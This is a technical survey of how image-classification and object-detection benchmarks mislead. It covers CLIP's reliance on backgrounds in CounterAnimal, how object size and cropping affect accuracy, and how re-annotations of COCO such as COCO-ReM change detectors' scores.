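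The CLIP model they used recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees. The next table gives results for all 45 animals. The number after each CLIP model's size is the width of its image patches in pixels. DataComp-1B is a web collection filtered for quality.

| Model | Training images | Common | Uncommon | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
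| CLIP, ViT-B/32 (used to choose the photographs) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 points |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |
| CLIP, ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points |

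Larger models and models trained on filtered images lost less accuracy, but adding more training images made no consistent difference. Wang, Lin and colleagues also found that supervised classifiers lost less accuracy than CLIP models, the reverse of what earlier tests had suggested.

At least one later result suggests that the advantage of supervised classifiers is not general. In tests by Janouskova and colleagues, the supervised classifier ConvNeXt lost 15.7 points on the uncommon backgrounds, while the largest CLIP model in the table, which has almost the same accuracy on common backgrounds, lost only 10.6. However, ConvNeXt is a single, fairly small classifier, and the two teams may have prepared the images differently.

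### Why the tests disagree about CLIP

CounterAnimal's photographs were chosen to be difficult for a CLIP model. Other CLIP models probably share more of that model's weaknesses than supervised classifiers do. Spuriosity rankings come from an ImageNet-trained network, and there CLIP did better on images with weak cues than its accuracy on the others would predict. In both cases, the kind of model used to choose the images did worse. Wang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they biased the selection towards CLIP to expose the cues it relies on, but this makes CounterAnimal unsuitable for deciding which kind of model is more robust.

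*From What to How* (2025) used 50 cues from Spurious ImageNet and others found in CLIP itself. CLIP was more robust to these cues than linear classifiers were, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. CLIP did worse with written text in images and with ambiguous class names such as "crane".

Recent work also questions whether CounterAnimal measures backgrounds at all. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually has them folded, so the animal looks different too. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masked parts of the photographs to see which ones CLIP relied on, and attributed the errors mainly to viewpoint, size and confusion between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animal from its surroundings before classifying it, and the drops of two strong CLIP models, about 10 and 6 points, hardly changed. Similarly,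 when Janouskova and colleagues gave ConvNeXt only the detected object, about three-quarters of its drop remained (11.6 of 15.7 points), although a box around an animal still includes a little background.

CounterAnimal nevertheless remains in use as a background test. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, trains on the common group and tests on the uncommon one. A drop in performance between the two groups can also come from differences in the animals' size or pose.

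*Concept Regions Matter* introduced COVAR, a test that uses generated images to vary background, viewpoint and size systematically, and applied it to 18 CLIP models. *SpurLens* (2025) extended the search for cues to multimodal language models. GPT-4 proposed 32 possible cues for each of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. For each cue, the researchers compared how often a model recognised the object in the 50 images where the cue was strongest and the 50 where it was weakest. For "tench", a freshwater fish, the largest difference was 22 points for Llama 3.2 and 5.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, with reeds as the cue in both cases. Picking the largest of 32 differences inflates the result, and with only 50 images on each side, chance could account for GPT-4o-mini's 5.3 points.

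## Measuring the effect of object size and position

Some of the background tests did not control for object size. Cropping ObjectNet's pictures removed background but also enlarged the objects, and CounterAnimal's two groups can differ in animal size as well as background. To separate the effects of size and background, researchers have pasted objects back into pictures at chosen sizes, rescaled whole images, and cropped images to single objects.

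### How large and how centred ImageNet's objects are

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, used ImageNet's bounding boxes to give every class two scores:

centre score = average of 1 − max(|x − 0.5|, |y − 0.5|)

size score = average of (w × h) ÷ (W × H)

Here x and y are the position of the box's centre, as fractions of the image's width and height. The box measures w by h pixels and the image W by H. Both averages run over the labelled objects in each image and then over the images of the class. A centre score of 1 means the objects are exactly in the middle, and the lowest possible score is 0.5.

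In a hypothetical photograph 500 pixels wide and 400 high, a whippet's bounding box is 200 pixels wide and 240 high. The box's centre is 350 pixels from the left edge and 220 from the top, or 0.70 of the image's width and 0.55 of its height. It is therefore 0.20 from the image's centre horizontally and 0.05 vertically. The centre score uses only the larger offset, so it is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The size score is the box's area divided by the image's area, or 48,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.24.

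This whippet would be small for ImageNet, where the average size score is about 0.5. Most classes are also strongly centred, and objects rarely appear in the corners. Because a box always includes some background, the objects themselves fill less than half the frame on average. The standard test crop then makes them more prominent. For example, a square box that covers half of a 4:3 photograph and sits in the middle covers about 87% of the cropped image the model receives.

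"Toyshop" has the highest centre and size scores. "Volleyball" has the lowest centre score and "balance beam" the lowest size score, and both are among the 15 difficult classes in Hard ImageNet. Moayeri and colleagues had noticed that objects in those classes are smaller and less centred than objects in RIVAL10, and attributed models' greater reliance on spurious cues to this difference.

Fatima and colleagues looked for the same relationship across all 1,000 classes. They painted the objects out of the validation images and measured how often a ConvNeXt classifier still gave the original label. Classes with small or off-centre objects tended to keep more of their accuracy, though the correlation was weak. The method itself probably produces part of the correlation, because removing an object that fills 80% of the frame leaves little background, while removing one that fills 10% leaves most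 of the image. The correlation would therefore appear even if classifiers ignored the background whenever they could see the object.

### Shrinking and moving the object

A better test keeps the object visible and varies its size. *SI-Score* (2021), a synthetic dataset, varies the size, location and rotation of pasted objects.

Fatima and colleagues added a choice of background and called the result Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. They made it as follows:

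1. They cut out the contents of each object's bounding box, then painted the object out of the original picture with software that fills the hole to match its surroundings.
2. They resized the picture to 224 by 224 pixels and the cut-out to a square of 56, 84 or 112 pixels, which is 6%, 14% or 25% of the frame.
3. They pasted the cut-out into the centre or the top right corner, either of its own painted-out picture or of a random one.

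The test set has 50 images per class for each of the 12 combinations. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 that scores 76.13% on ordinary validation images.

| Object size | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 65.87% | 64.16% | 46.58% | 46.57% |
| 84 pixels | 56.46% | 52.47% | 28.44% | 27.37% |
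| 56 pixels | 38.62% | 32.53% | 8.71% | 7.03% |

Changing the background lowers accuracy by 19.29 points for a centred object of 112 pixels and by 29.91 points for one of 56 pixels. Because accuracy at 56 pixels was already low, the network loses 77% of its correct answers at that size, compared with 29% at 112 pixels.

Position matters much less than size for this ResNet-50. Moving a 112-pixel object to the corner of its own background lowers accuracy by 1.7 points, and moving it on a random background makes no difference. At all three sizes, changing the background lowers accuracy slightly less when the object is in the corner than when it is in the centre. These figures therefore do not support another conclusion by Fatima and colleagues, that most models rely more on the background when the object is far from the centre.

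Position had a larger effect when the backgrounds were chosen to be misleading. In a second version of the test, objects from ten classes, mostly dogs, were placed on scenes that strongly suggest another class, such as "volleyball" or "snorkel". ConvNeXt recognised 45.4% of the 112-pixel objects in the centre and only 17.0% in the corner. The simplest interpretation is that a central position helps only when the background strongly suggests another class. Not every network showed this pattern, and CoAtNet did slightly better with objects in the corner.

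The comparison between own and random backgrounds isolates the effect of the background less well than the background gap in ImageNet-9, where the object moves to a new picture in both cases. In this comparison, a cut-out pasted onto its own background partly blends in, whereas its rectangular edge stands out on a random one. The random picture may also contain other ImageNet objects that were not painted out, and a network that names one of them is marked wrong even though its answer is valid.

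### Does heavier augmentation increase the reliance?

Augmentation means randomly altering training images to make them more varied. Fatima and colleagues compared the plain ResNet-50 with one trained using a recipe with heavier augmentation, which raised accuracy on ordinary images from 76.13% to 80.33%. But changing the background behind a centred 112-pixel object lowered accuracy by 27.81 points for the network trained with the heavier recipe, compared with 19.29 points for the plain one. The table compares both with the other networks they tested.

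| Network | Ordinary images | Own background | Random background | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain | 76.13% | 65.87% | 46.58% | 19.29 points |
| ResNet-50, heavier augmentation | 80.33% | 72.93% | 45.12% | 27.81 points |
| ResNet-50, another version | 80.20% | 72.43% | 55.85% | 16.58 points |
| ViT-B, CLIP, then ImageNet | 81.92% | 71.31% | 46.43% | 24.88 points |
| CoAtNet | 83.59% | 72.70% | 45.45% | 27.25 points |
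| MViTv2 | 83.77% | 70.51% | 48.00% | 22.51 points |
| Hiera | 84.48% | 74.07% | 47.26% | 26.81 points |
| ConvNeXt | 85.86% | 79.82% | 67.43% | 12.39 points |

CutMix, which is part of the heavier recipe, could explain the larger fall. It pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and divides the label between them by area. If the rectangle covers a quarter of the picture, the network learns to give a quarter of the weight to the rectangle and three quarters to everything else. A 112-pixel object covers a quarter of the test image, so a network that has learned this rule well would favour the background. The paper has no run that isolates CutMix, so this explanation is a guess.

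The third ResNet-50 makes any general claim about augmentation doubtful. It is as accurate on ordinary images as the heavily augmented one, yet its accuracy falls less than the plain network's. The table also doesn't show the pattern found in ImageNet-9, where more accurate networks tended to have smaller background gaps. ConvNeXt does best here, but it also had extra training images. Fatima and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The figures here are from the preprint, so anyone quoting them should check them against the journal's tables.

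Fatima and colleagues retrained the third ResNet-50 on equal numbers of altered images from all 12 combinations. Its accuracy on centred 56-pixel objects with random backgrounds rose from 11.8% to 54.6%, and the fall at 112 pixels shrank from 16.6 points to 1.9. The improvement may partly come from learning to detect a pasted rectangle, which would not help on real photographs. Still, 56 pixels evidently hold enough detail to identify more than half of the objects. Retraining removed almost half of the original failures at that size, so those failures came from the network's original training rather than from a lack of pixels.

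### Objects look larger in training than in testing

Ordinary training creates a similar mismatch in size. In the usual recipe, each training image is a random part of a photograph, covering between 8% and 100% of its area, enlarged or reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. Testing uses the standard central crop, 224 pixels out of 256. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, worked out the consequence for a square photograph:

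size in testing ÷ size in training = σ × (256 ÷ 224)

σ is the side of the random training crop as a fraction of the photograph's side. Suppose that an object is 100 pixels wide in a photograph of 400 by 400. A training crop of 200 by 200 pixels has σ = 0.5, and enlarging it to 224 makes the object 112 pixels wide. In testing, the photograph shrinks from 400 pixels to 256, so the same object is only 64 pixels wide. Averaged over all the random crops, the ratio is about 0.8, and at the extreme an object in testing can be a third of its size in training. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) points out that not everyone uses these crop settings, but that some mismatch usually remains.

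Larger test images should therefore suit the network better, and up to a point they do. Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at 224 pixels and tested it at several sizes:

| Test image | 128 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.4% | 78.3% | 77.7% | 76.6% |

The best test size, 288 pixels, is about 1.3 times the training size, close to the 1.25 that would cancel the average mismatch. Larger images also contain more detail, which could explain some of the gain. But Touvron and colleagues found that models tested at 224 pixels did better when trained at 160 than at 224. Training on less detail can hardly help by itself, so the match in object size must matter.

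Accuracy drops again beyond 320 pixels because changing the image size also changes the network's activations. ResNet-50 averages its features over a grid before classifying, and the grid grows from 7 by 7 cells at 224 pixels to 14 by 14 at 448. The averages then fall outside the range the final layer was trained on. Touvron and colleagues corrected this by briefly retraining the last layers at the test size, which brought accuracy to 79.8% at 320 pixels.

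Changing only the test image size from 224 to 288 pixels raised the score by 1.4 points, or 700 more photographs classified correctly. This gain is four times EfficientNetV2's lead over SigLIP2-g on the original labels.

### Zooming in on the object

If classifiers recognise large objects better, zooming in should help them with small ones. According to Fatima and colleagues, Taesiri and colleagues tested this by enlarging images to several scales and cropping them around different points. Central crops gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so objects are mostly centred even in these deliberately difficult datasets.

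Taesiri and colleagues also built ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that a CLIP model misclassified at all 324 zoom settings. Classifiers with 224-pixel inputs scored below 19% on it. Since zooming didn't correct CLIP's errors, the images are probably hard for reasons other than object size and position.

Counting an image as solved if any of 324 attempts succeeds is very generous, so the solved images are not necessarily all easy once a classifier looks in the right place. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would solve 28% of the images if the attempts were independent. A working system also has to choose its zoom without knowing the correct label. The fixed central crop that Janouskova and colleagues used on ObjectNet needs no such knowledge and still raised accuracy, so it is a fairer guide. *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* likewise found that models did significantly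 better on ObjectNet when they received only the contents of the object's box.

### Classifying cropped objects in ImageNet

On ImageNet itself, cropping to the object appears to do the opposite. Volkov and colleagues used the boxes they had drawn for ReImageNet to make several tests:

- **All crops** uses every box as a separate image, 96,051 in total. The crops cover 33% of the original photograph on average.
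- **Largest crop** uses only the largest box in each photograph.
- **Expanded crops** widens each box as far as possible without touching another. It leaves out boxes that already overlap, which reduces the number to 38,628, with an average area of 82%.

EVA-02 scores 91.4% on whole images, 58.0% on all crops (a loss of 33.5 points) and 77.8% on expanded crops (a loss of 13.6 points). Volkov and colleagues conclude that supervised models lose up to 33 points when the scene is removed, and that multimodal language models are much more robust. They also suggest that supervised models have had little training on small, tightly cropped objects.

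Besides the amount of scene shown, the tests differ in how they score answers and weight photographs. On a whole image, a model is correct if it names any of the labelled objects, while on a crop it has to name the one in the box. A photograph with six boxes counts six times among the crops but only once among the whole images.

ReImageNet's other figures allow a correction for the first difference. EVA-02 scores 91.52% on the 31,448 images with one valid class. On the 16,666 images with several, its answer matches the class of the largest object 58.80% of the time. Combining the two, EVA-02 would score 80.2% on whole images if only the largest object counted. The second column below gives this figure for four models.

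| Model | Whole image, any valid class | Whole image, largest object only | Largest crop | Expanded crops | All crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 80.2% | 80.6% | 77.8% | 58.0% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3% | 77.6% | 79.6% | 76.7% | 63.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.0% | 78.5% | 82.2% | 78.9% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 65.8% | 69.8% | 65.8% | 59.7% |

Under the same rule, EVA-02 does about as well on the largest crop as on the whole image, and the other three models do better on the crop. Removing the scene may still have hurt accuracy, because a crop also indicates which object to name and makes it larger, and these advantages could hide a loss. But EVA-02's apparent 10.8-point drop from whole images to largest crops can't be attributed to missing context.

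The rest of the 33.5-point loss comes from the other boxes. Subtracting the largest crops from all crops leaves about 48,000 secondary objects. EVA-02 identifies about a third of these, compared with about half for Gemma 4 and 60% for SigLIP2-g. Many of these objects are small, and their crops blur when enlarged. A sock 40 pixels wide, for example, has to be enlarged about 11 times to fill EVA-02's 448-pixel input.

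Low resolution can't explain the gap of more than 25 points between the models, because SigLIP2-g was tested on the same blurred socks. The gap and the improvement that Fatima and colleagues obtained by retraining both fit the suggestion that supervised classifiers get too little training on such objects. For the smallest objects, lost context probably matters too, because Volkov and colleagues found that people could recognise some of them only from their surroundings.

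The results on expanded crops do not show how much context contributes. Volkov and colleagues take the higher scores on these crops as confirmation that more context helps, but the expanded set excludes every overlapping box, so the two tests contain different objects. All four models also score lower on expanded crops than on largest crops, even though expanded crops show far more of the scene. The choice of objects evidently affects the score at least as much as context does. A cleaner experiment would crop the same boxes tightly and loosely, score both against the same label, and group the results by the object's size in pixels.

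People don't always notice the largest object in an image first. ReImageNet's annotators marked a small hockey puck as dominant in one image, but not a doormat that fills most of another. In 323 images with several valid classes, all the dominant objects belong to a single class. The multimodal language models Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 named that class in 82.0% and 79.6% of these images, compared with 74.3% for EVA-02 and 63.2% for EfficientNetV2. Qwen3-VL, also a multimodal language model, named it in only 67.8%, so not all such models share the advantage. Because there are so few images, each figure has a standard error of 2 to 3 points.

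### Object size in COCO

COCO's scoring code reports AP separately for three sizes, based on the number of pixels inside an object's outline. The organisers give the share of objects in each:

| Size | Area in pixels | Share of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Below 32 × 32 (1,024) | About 41% |
| Medium | From 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 (9,216) | About 34% |
| Large | Above 96 × 96 | About 24% |

These objects are much smaller than ImageNet's. In a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, a common size in COCO, a small object covers less than 0.34% of the frame and a large one can cover as little as 3%. Even the smallest cut-outs in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, at 6% of the frame, would count as large by COCO's standard. Results from that test are therefore weak evidence about COCO's small objects.

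To calculate AP for small objects, the code ignores all true boxes of other sizes, along with any unmatched predictions outside the small range. The rest of the procedure is the same as for overall AP. Because an object's size is the area inside its outline rather than its box, a thin diagonal object such as a ski can count as small even if its box is large.

Detectors usually score much lower on small objects than on large ones, partly because small objects have fewer pixels. The overlap rule also penalises the same placement error more heavily on a small object. If a predicted box is the right size but 3 pixels too far to one side, its IoU with a true box 16 pixels wide is 13 ÷ 19, or 0.68, which passes four of COCO's ten thresholds. With a true box 160 pixels wide, the IoU is 157 ÷ 163, or 0.96, which passes all ten. A low AP for small objects can mean that a detector misses them or that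 it finds them but places the boxes slightly wrong. Comparing AP50 with AP, both computed on small objects only, helps distinguish these cases because AP50 still counts the slightly misplaced box as correct.

Errors in the ground-truth boxes also affect scores more for small objects. If an annotator misplaces a box by 3 pixels, a detector can lose most of its credit for a small object but none for a large one. Annotators are also more likely to overlook small objects, and correct detections of those unlabeled objects count as false positives.

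## Checking COCO's annotations

COCO's annotators missed large objects as well as small ones, and made other kinds of mistakes. Three teams have since corrected the annotations, each in a different way. In one team's tests every detector scored higher on the corrected annotations, and in another's every detector scored lower. These results are compatible because the two teams mostly corrected different faults.

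### Four kinds of fault

Some objects have no annotation at all. In some pictures of apples or doughnuts, for example, only some of the pieces have an outline.

Other objects have loose outlines. Annotators clicked around each object and the software joined the clicks with straight lines, which cut across curves. The software had no eraser, so the outline of a pair of scissors includes the holes in the handles. Where figurines stand in front of a television, some outlines go around them and others go straight across. If an outline is careless, the box derived from it can also be in the wrong place.

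Some objects are labeled with the wrong class, or with two classes. Singh and colleagues found 410 pairs of nearly identical outlines in the validation set, and the two outlines in a pair often had different classes. An armchair, for example, might be labeled as both a "chair" and a "couch". A detector that reports only a chair gets credit for the chair but is also scored as missing a couch.

A single COCO annotation can outline a whole group of objects. If a detector outlines every banana in a bunch separately, each outline may overlap the annotated bunch too little to match it. Each outline then counts as a false positive, and the bunch counts as missed.

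### How one missing chair changes the score

Suppose a picture shows three chairs, but the annotators outlined only two. Detector A finds all three, and detector B finds only the two annotated chairs. The table shows their scores at a single overlap threshold, before and after someone annotates the third chair.

| Detector | Annotated chairs | Precision | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
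| A | Two | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| A | Three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | Two | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | Three | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

With two annotated chairs, A's third box counts as a false positive. If that box is A's most confident prediction, average precision falls to 0.67. If it is the least confident, average precision stays at 1.00, because A has already found both annotated chairs by then. Annotating the third chair can therefore raise A's average precision but not lower it, while B's recall falls by a third. Whether a detector's overall score rises or falls depends on how many of the newly annotated objects it had already found.

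### Sharper outlines raise the scores

Singh and colleagues corrected the validation set in three stages and called the result COCO-ReM, for "refined masks" (a mask is the set of pixels inside an outline):

1. They redrew every outline with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whatever object a user indicates with a box or a few clicks. They gave SAM the original box, slightly enlarged, and then points where its outline disagreed with the original one. They did this ten times per object and kept the pixels that most of the runs included. They then inspected every new outline and corrected about 900 poor ones.
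2. They added objects from LVIS, a later dataset that labels COCO's photographs with 1,203 categories. Where LVIS had more objects of a class in an image than COCO did, they used the LVIS outlines instead. They also accepted 1,056 outlines from about 2,500 confident predictions by detectors trained on LVIS.
3. They chose one class for each of the 410 pairs and marked about 100 remaining groups as crowds.

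The number of objects rose 11%, from 36,781 to 40,689. The training set went through only the automatic steps and grew 27%, to 1,093,027 objects.

Singh and colleagues then scored fifty detectors, all trained on the original annotations. These scores are AP for outlines rather than boxes. All fifty were higher on COCO-ReM, and the best detector rose from 52.0 to 59.7. To see which corrections mattered, the researchers averaged the scores of four strong detectors after each step:

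| Annotations | Objects | Average AP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36,781 | 49.6 |
| Redrawn outlines | 36,781 | 57.3 |
| Redrawn outlines and LVIS objects | 41,168 | 55.6 |
| Final COCO-ReM | 40,689 | 55.5 |

Redrawing the outlines raised AP by 7.7 points, and adding objects lowered it by 1.7. Singh and colleagues attribute the small drop to the larger number of objects, saying that AP tends to be higher on smaller test sets. Judging from the chairs, a more direct reason may be that the detectors miss some of the added objects.

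The gain comes at strict overlap thresholds. For Mask2Former with its largest backbone (the part of a network that extracts features), AP at the 0.50 threshold is 73.8 on both sets of annotations. At the 0.95 threshold, AP rises from 4.7 to 16.1. The detector was already finding the objects, but its outlines could not closely match the inaccurate outlines in the original annotations.

Mask2Former also scores higher than a version of ViTDet on COCO-ReM, though not on the original annotations. ViTDet is a detector that first predicts boxes and then outlines the object inside each. Mask2Former scores 49.7 to ViTDet's 50.0 on the original annotations, and 56.4 to 55.4 on COCO-ReM. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in other pairs of models and attribute it to Mask2Former's visibly sharper outlines.

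Because SAM produced the new outlines, COCO-ReM could favour detectors whose outlines resemble SAM's. The researchers inspected every validation outline, which reduces this risk but cannot exclude it, because a person may accept any of several reasonable outlines. Singh and colleagues do cite some independent support for using SAM. In an earlier study, people rated its outlines above those of a ViTDet model, even though the ViTDet model had the higher COCO score.

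The same four detectors scored lower on COCO-ReM than on the original COCO for 11 of the 80 classes, including scissors, bowls and dining tables. They had learned from the original training set to fill in the handles of scissors and to include the dishes in the outline of a table. Repeating the annotators' habits had raised their scores on the original COCO, as it had for supervised classifiers on ImageNet.

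Better training annotations also help. A ViTDet model trained on COCO-ReM did about as well as a model three times its size trained on the original annotations. Part of this gain may come from training and testing on outlines drawn in the same style.

### Annotating every object lowers them

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated COCO's 5,000 validation images from scratch. For each image and class, three annotators in turn marked every possible object with a point, including doubtful ones. Each could see the earlier points and added any that were missing. Two annotators then drew or corrected a box for each point, and at least 11 annotators chose a class for the box or answered "can't solve". Experts then removed duplicate boxes.

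An annotator took 2.5 seconds on average to search one image for one class, so three annotators searching for 80 classes need ten minutes per image in total. At that rate, just placing the points would take nearly 20,000 hours for COCO's 118,000 training images. The project had 5,000 hours for four datasets, so it did not cover COCO's training set.

The number of objects in the validation images rose 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487, counting those on which more than half of the annotators' answers agreed. Penquitt and colleagues required at least 80% agreement when calculating AP. The scores below are for boxes, from detectors trained on the original annotations. Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and OWL-ViT are open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever classes a user names in text.

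| Detector | AP, original annotations | AP, new annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 |
| YOLO-World | 44.5 | 43.8 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 |

All six scores fall, mainly because the detectors miss many of the added objects, as detector B missed the third chair. Lowering the required agreement to 50% makes the scores fall slightly further, so the strict requirement did not cause the drop. Kim, Munsif and colleagues (2025) note in *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* that an earlier manual re-annotation of COCO also tended to lower AP.

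Penquitt and colleagues call the rankings largely stable, but two pairs of adjacent models swap places. YOLOv8-L moves ahead of RT-DETR-L, though the two are close enough on both sets of annotations to treat as a tie. YOLO-World also moves ahead of Faster R-CNN, which is more notable because Faster R-CNN had been 2.6 points ahead.

### How many boxes are missing?

Penquitt and colleagues counted faults by comparing each new box with the original ones. If a new box has an IoU of at most 0.1 with every original box, the object was missing. If its best overlap is between 0.1 and 0.5, the original box was misaligned. The totals depend heavily on how tall an object must be and how many annotators must agree about it:

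| Minimum height | Minimum agreement | Missing | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 16,219 | 7,736 |
| None | 80% | 11,855 | 6,152 |
| 25 pixels | 50% | 7,224 | 5,570 |
| 25 pixels | 80% | 5,949 | 4,781 |
| 40 pixels | 50% | 3,182 | 3,983 |
| 40 pixels | 80% | 2,685 | 3,497 |

Under the loosest rule, 16,219 boxes are missing, equal to 44% of the original annotations. Under the strictest, 2,685 are missing, or 7%. Most of the difference comes from the size requirement. Requiring a height of 40 pixels lowers the count of missing boxes by 80%, while requiring more agreement lowers it by 27%.

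Penquitt and colleagues counted more misaligned boxes than missing ones among COCO objects at least 40 pixels high. This contradicts their conclusion that missing boxes are COCO's main fault under all these rules. For someone who cares only about large objects, misaligned boxes are therefore a bigger concern than missing ones.

Many of the objects without boxes belong to dense groups that COCO's annotators deliberately marked as crowds, so the missing boxes are not mistakes. The new annotations give each member of such a group its own box. Missing one of these objects now lowers a detector's recall, whereas before it had no effect on the score.

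Wrong classes are much rarer. The comparison found 254 at the 50% level, or 0.7% of the original annotations, counting only boxes with an IoU above 0.7. This is probably an underestimate, because the comparison misses a wrong label when the new annotations have no closely matching box with a valid class. When an expert checked 200 random original labels, 6 were certainly wrong (3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4% to 6.4%). The re-annotation did not measurably reduce this kind of error, as 7 of 199 new labels clearly conflicted with the experts' judgement.

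### Reconciling a 40% increase with a 13% miss rate

Three experts also split 600 of the images among them and searched for missing objects. They counted 4,666 objects, of which the original annotations had missed 13.1% and the new ones 6.1%. The 13.1% seems far too low, given that the dataset gained 40% more objects.

The two percentages differ partly because the miss rate is a share of all the objects the experts counted, while the increase is a share of the original annotations. If the original annotations include 86.9% of the objects, adding the rest increases the number of annotations by 13.1 ÷ 86.9, or about 15%.

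The remaining gap, between 15% and 40%, probably comes from dense groups. The review was meant to cover every visible object, but the experts may not have counted each book on a shelf or each spectator in a stadium. They counted 7.8 objects per image, whereas the new annotations average 10.3. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because even if the number of objects per image had a standard deviation of 12, the average over 600 images would have a standard error of only about 0.5.

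The counts by class fit this explanation. Five classes that often appear in groups account for 78% of the net increase:

| Class | Original annotations | New annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 11,004 | 16,667 |
| Book | 1,161 | 3,218 |
| Carrot | 371 | 2,039 |
| Chair | 1,791 | 2,892 |
| Apple | 239 | 1,186 |
| The other 75 classes | 22,215 | 25,485 |

The other 75 classes grew by 15%, the increase that the experts' miss rate implies. The exact match may be luck, but COCO-ReM's 11% is also much closer to 15% than to 40%. About 15% is therefore the better estimate of how many more annotations COCO would have if its annotators had not overlooked objects. The 40% figure also includes boxes added by boxing each member of a group separately.

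Despite the overall increase, thirty classes have fewer annotations than before, with televisions falling from 288 to 172. Penquitt and colleagues reviewed 3,057 original boxes that had no counterpart in the new set and judged that 2,037 of them belonged in the dataset. After further voting on the boxes' classes, they added back 1,553, which raised the total to 53,040 and cut the new annotations' miss rate from 6.1% to 3.6%.

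### Soft labels

Penquitt and colleagues kept the annotators' disagreements as soft labels, which give each class a probability based on the share of annotators who chose it. If 8 of 11 people call an object a cup, 2 call it a bowl and 1 answers "can't solve", the probabilities are 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09, whereas an ordinary label would record only "cup".

The annotators saw a suggested class first, which made some too ready to agree. For kitchen objects, the suggested class had an average probability of 0.90, compared with 0.73 when other annotators judged the same objects without a suggestion. For people, the averages were almost the same. One of the corrections multiplies the suggested class's probability by a fixed factor, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With a factor of 0.5, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82, but if the annotators agree unanimously,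 the probability stays at 1. After correction, the average for kitchen objects was 0.81, leaving a bias of about 7 points.

The soft labels match expert opinion only moderately well. Three experts rated how likely each of 199 objects was to belong to its suggested class, and the researchers sorted the average ratings into "clearly", "maybe" and "not". The soft labels fell into the same group as the experts' average for 63% of the objects. Individual experts agreed with the average 72% of the time, although each expert's own rating was part of that average.

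Soft labels make it possible to score a detector's uncertainty as well as its first choice. Penquitt and colleagues replaced precision in the AP calculation with a measure of similarity:

similarity = 1 − ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the detector's probability for class i, and qᵢ is the annotators'. If the annotators are split 0.7 to 0.3 between "cup" and "bowl" and the detector is certain of "cup", the similarity is 1 − ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7.

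Grounding DINO also comes first on this measure, with 55.1, but RT-DETR-L (49.1) is again ahead of YOLOv8-L (46.6), and YOLO-World (48.1) now is too. Some of these differences may come from how the researchers converted the detectors' outputs. Most of the detectors do not give a probability that a box contains only background, so the researchers had to construct one. Faster R-CNN, the only detector that predicts this probability directly, came closest to the soft labels on correctly located objects.

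### Can software find the errors?

Annotating 5,000 images took a lot of work, so software that could direct people to likely errors would help. The usual approach compares a detector's predictions with the annotations and flags disagreements. Penquitt and colleagues tested several such methods against the faults they had found under the loosest rule. They counted a flag as correct even if its IoU with the fault was only 0.1.

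| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every unmatched prediction | 2.1% | 98.3% | 4.1% |
| Rank unmatched predictions by confidence | 37.9% | 51.1% | 43.5% |
| MetaDetect | 29.5% | 32.8% | 31.1% |
| ObjectLab | 34.5% | 27.9% | 30.8% |
| Loss inspection | 13.9% | 31.1% | 19.2% |

Here, precision is the share of flags that are real faults, recall is the share of faults that are flagged, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The best method simply uses the detector's confidence. It finds about 12,400 of the roughly 24,200 faults in the set, but someone would have to check roughly 33,000 flags to confirm them. Each method's cut-off was the one that gave the highest F1 on these same faults, so results on new data would probably be somewhat worse. Loss inspection also used a different detector from the others, which may partly explain its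 low score.

Kim and colleagues went further and let software correct the annotations as well as find the errors. They called the result MJ-COCO. While training a detector, they recorded how badly it did on each image, using an adjusted error for the position of its boxes:

adjusted error = (original error ÷ M) × (1 + F)

M is the number of predicted boxes that match an annotation, and F is the number that match none. For an image with an original error of 6 and three matched boxes, the adjusted error is 2 if there are no unmatched boxes and 10 if there are four. A high adjusted error may mean that annotations are missing, that the detector is wrong, or that the picture is difficult. A second network learned the usual pattern of these and related measurements, and images that did not fit it became candidates for correction.

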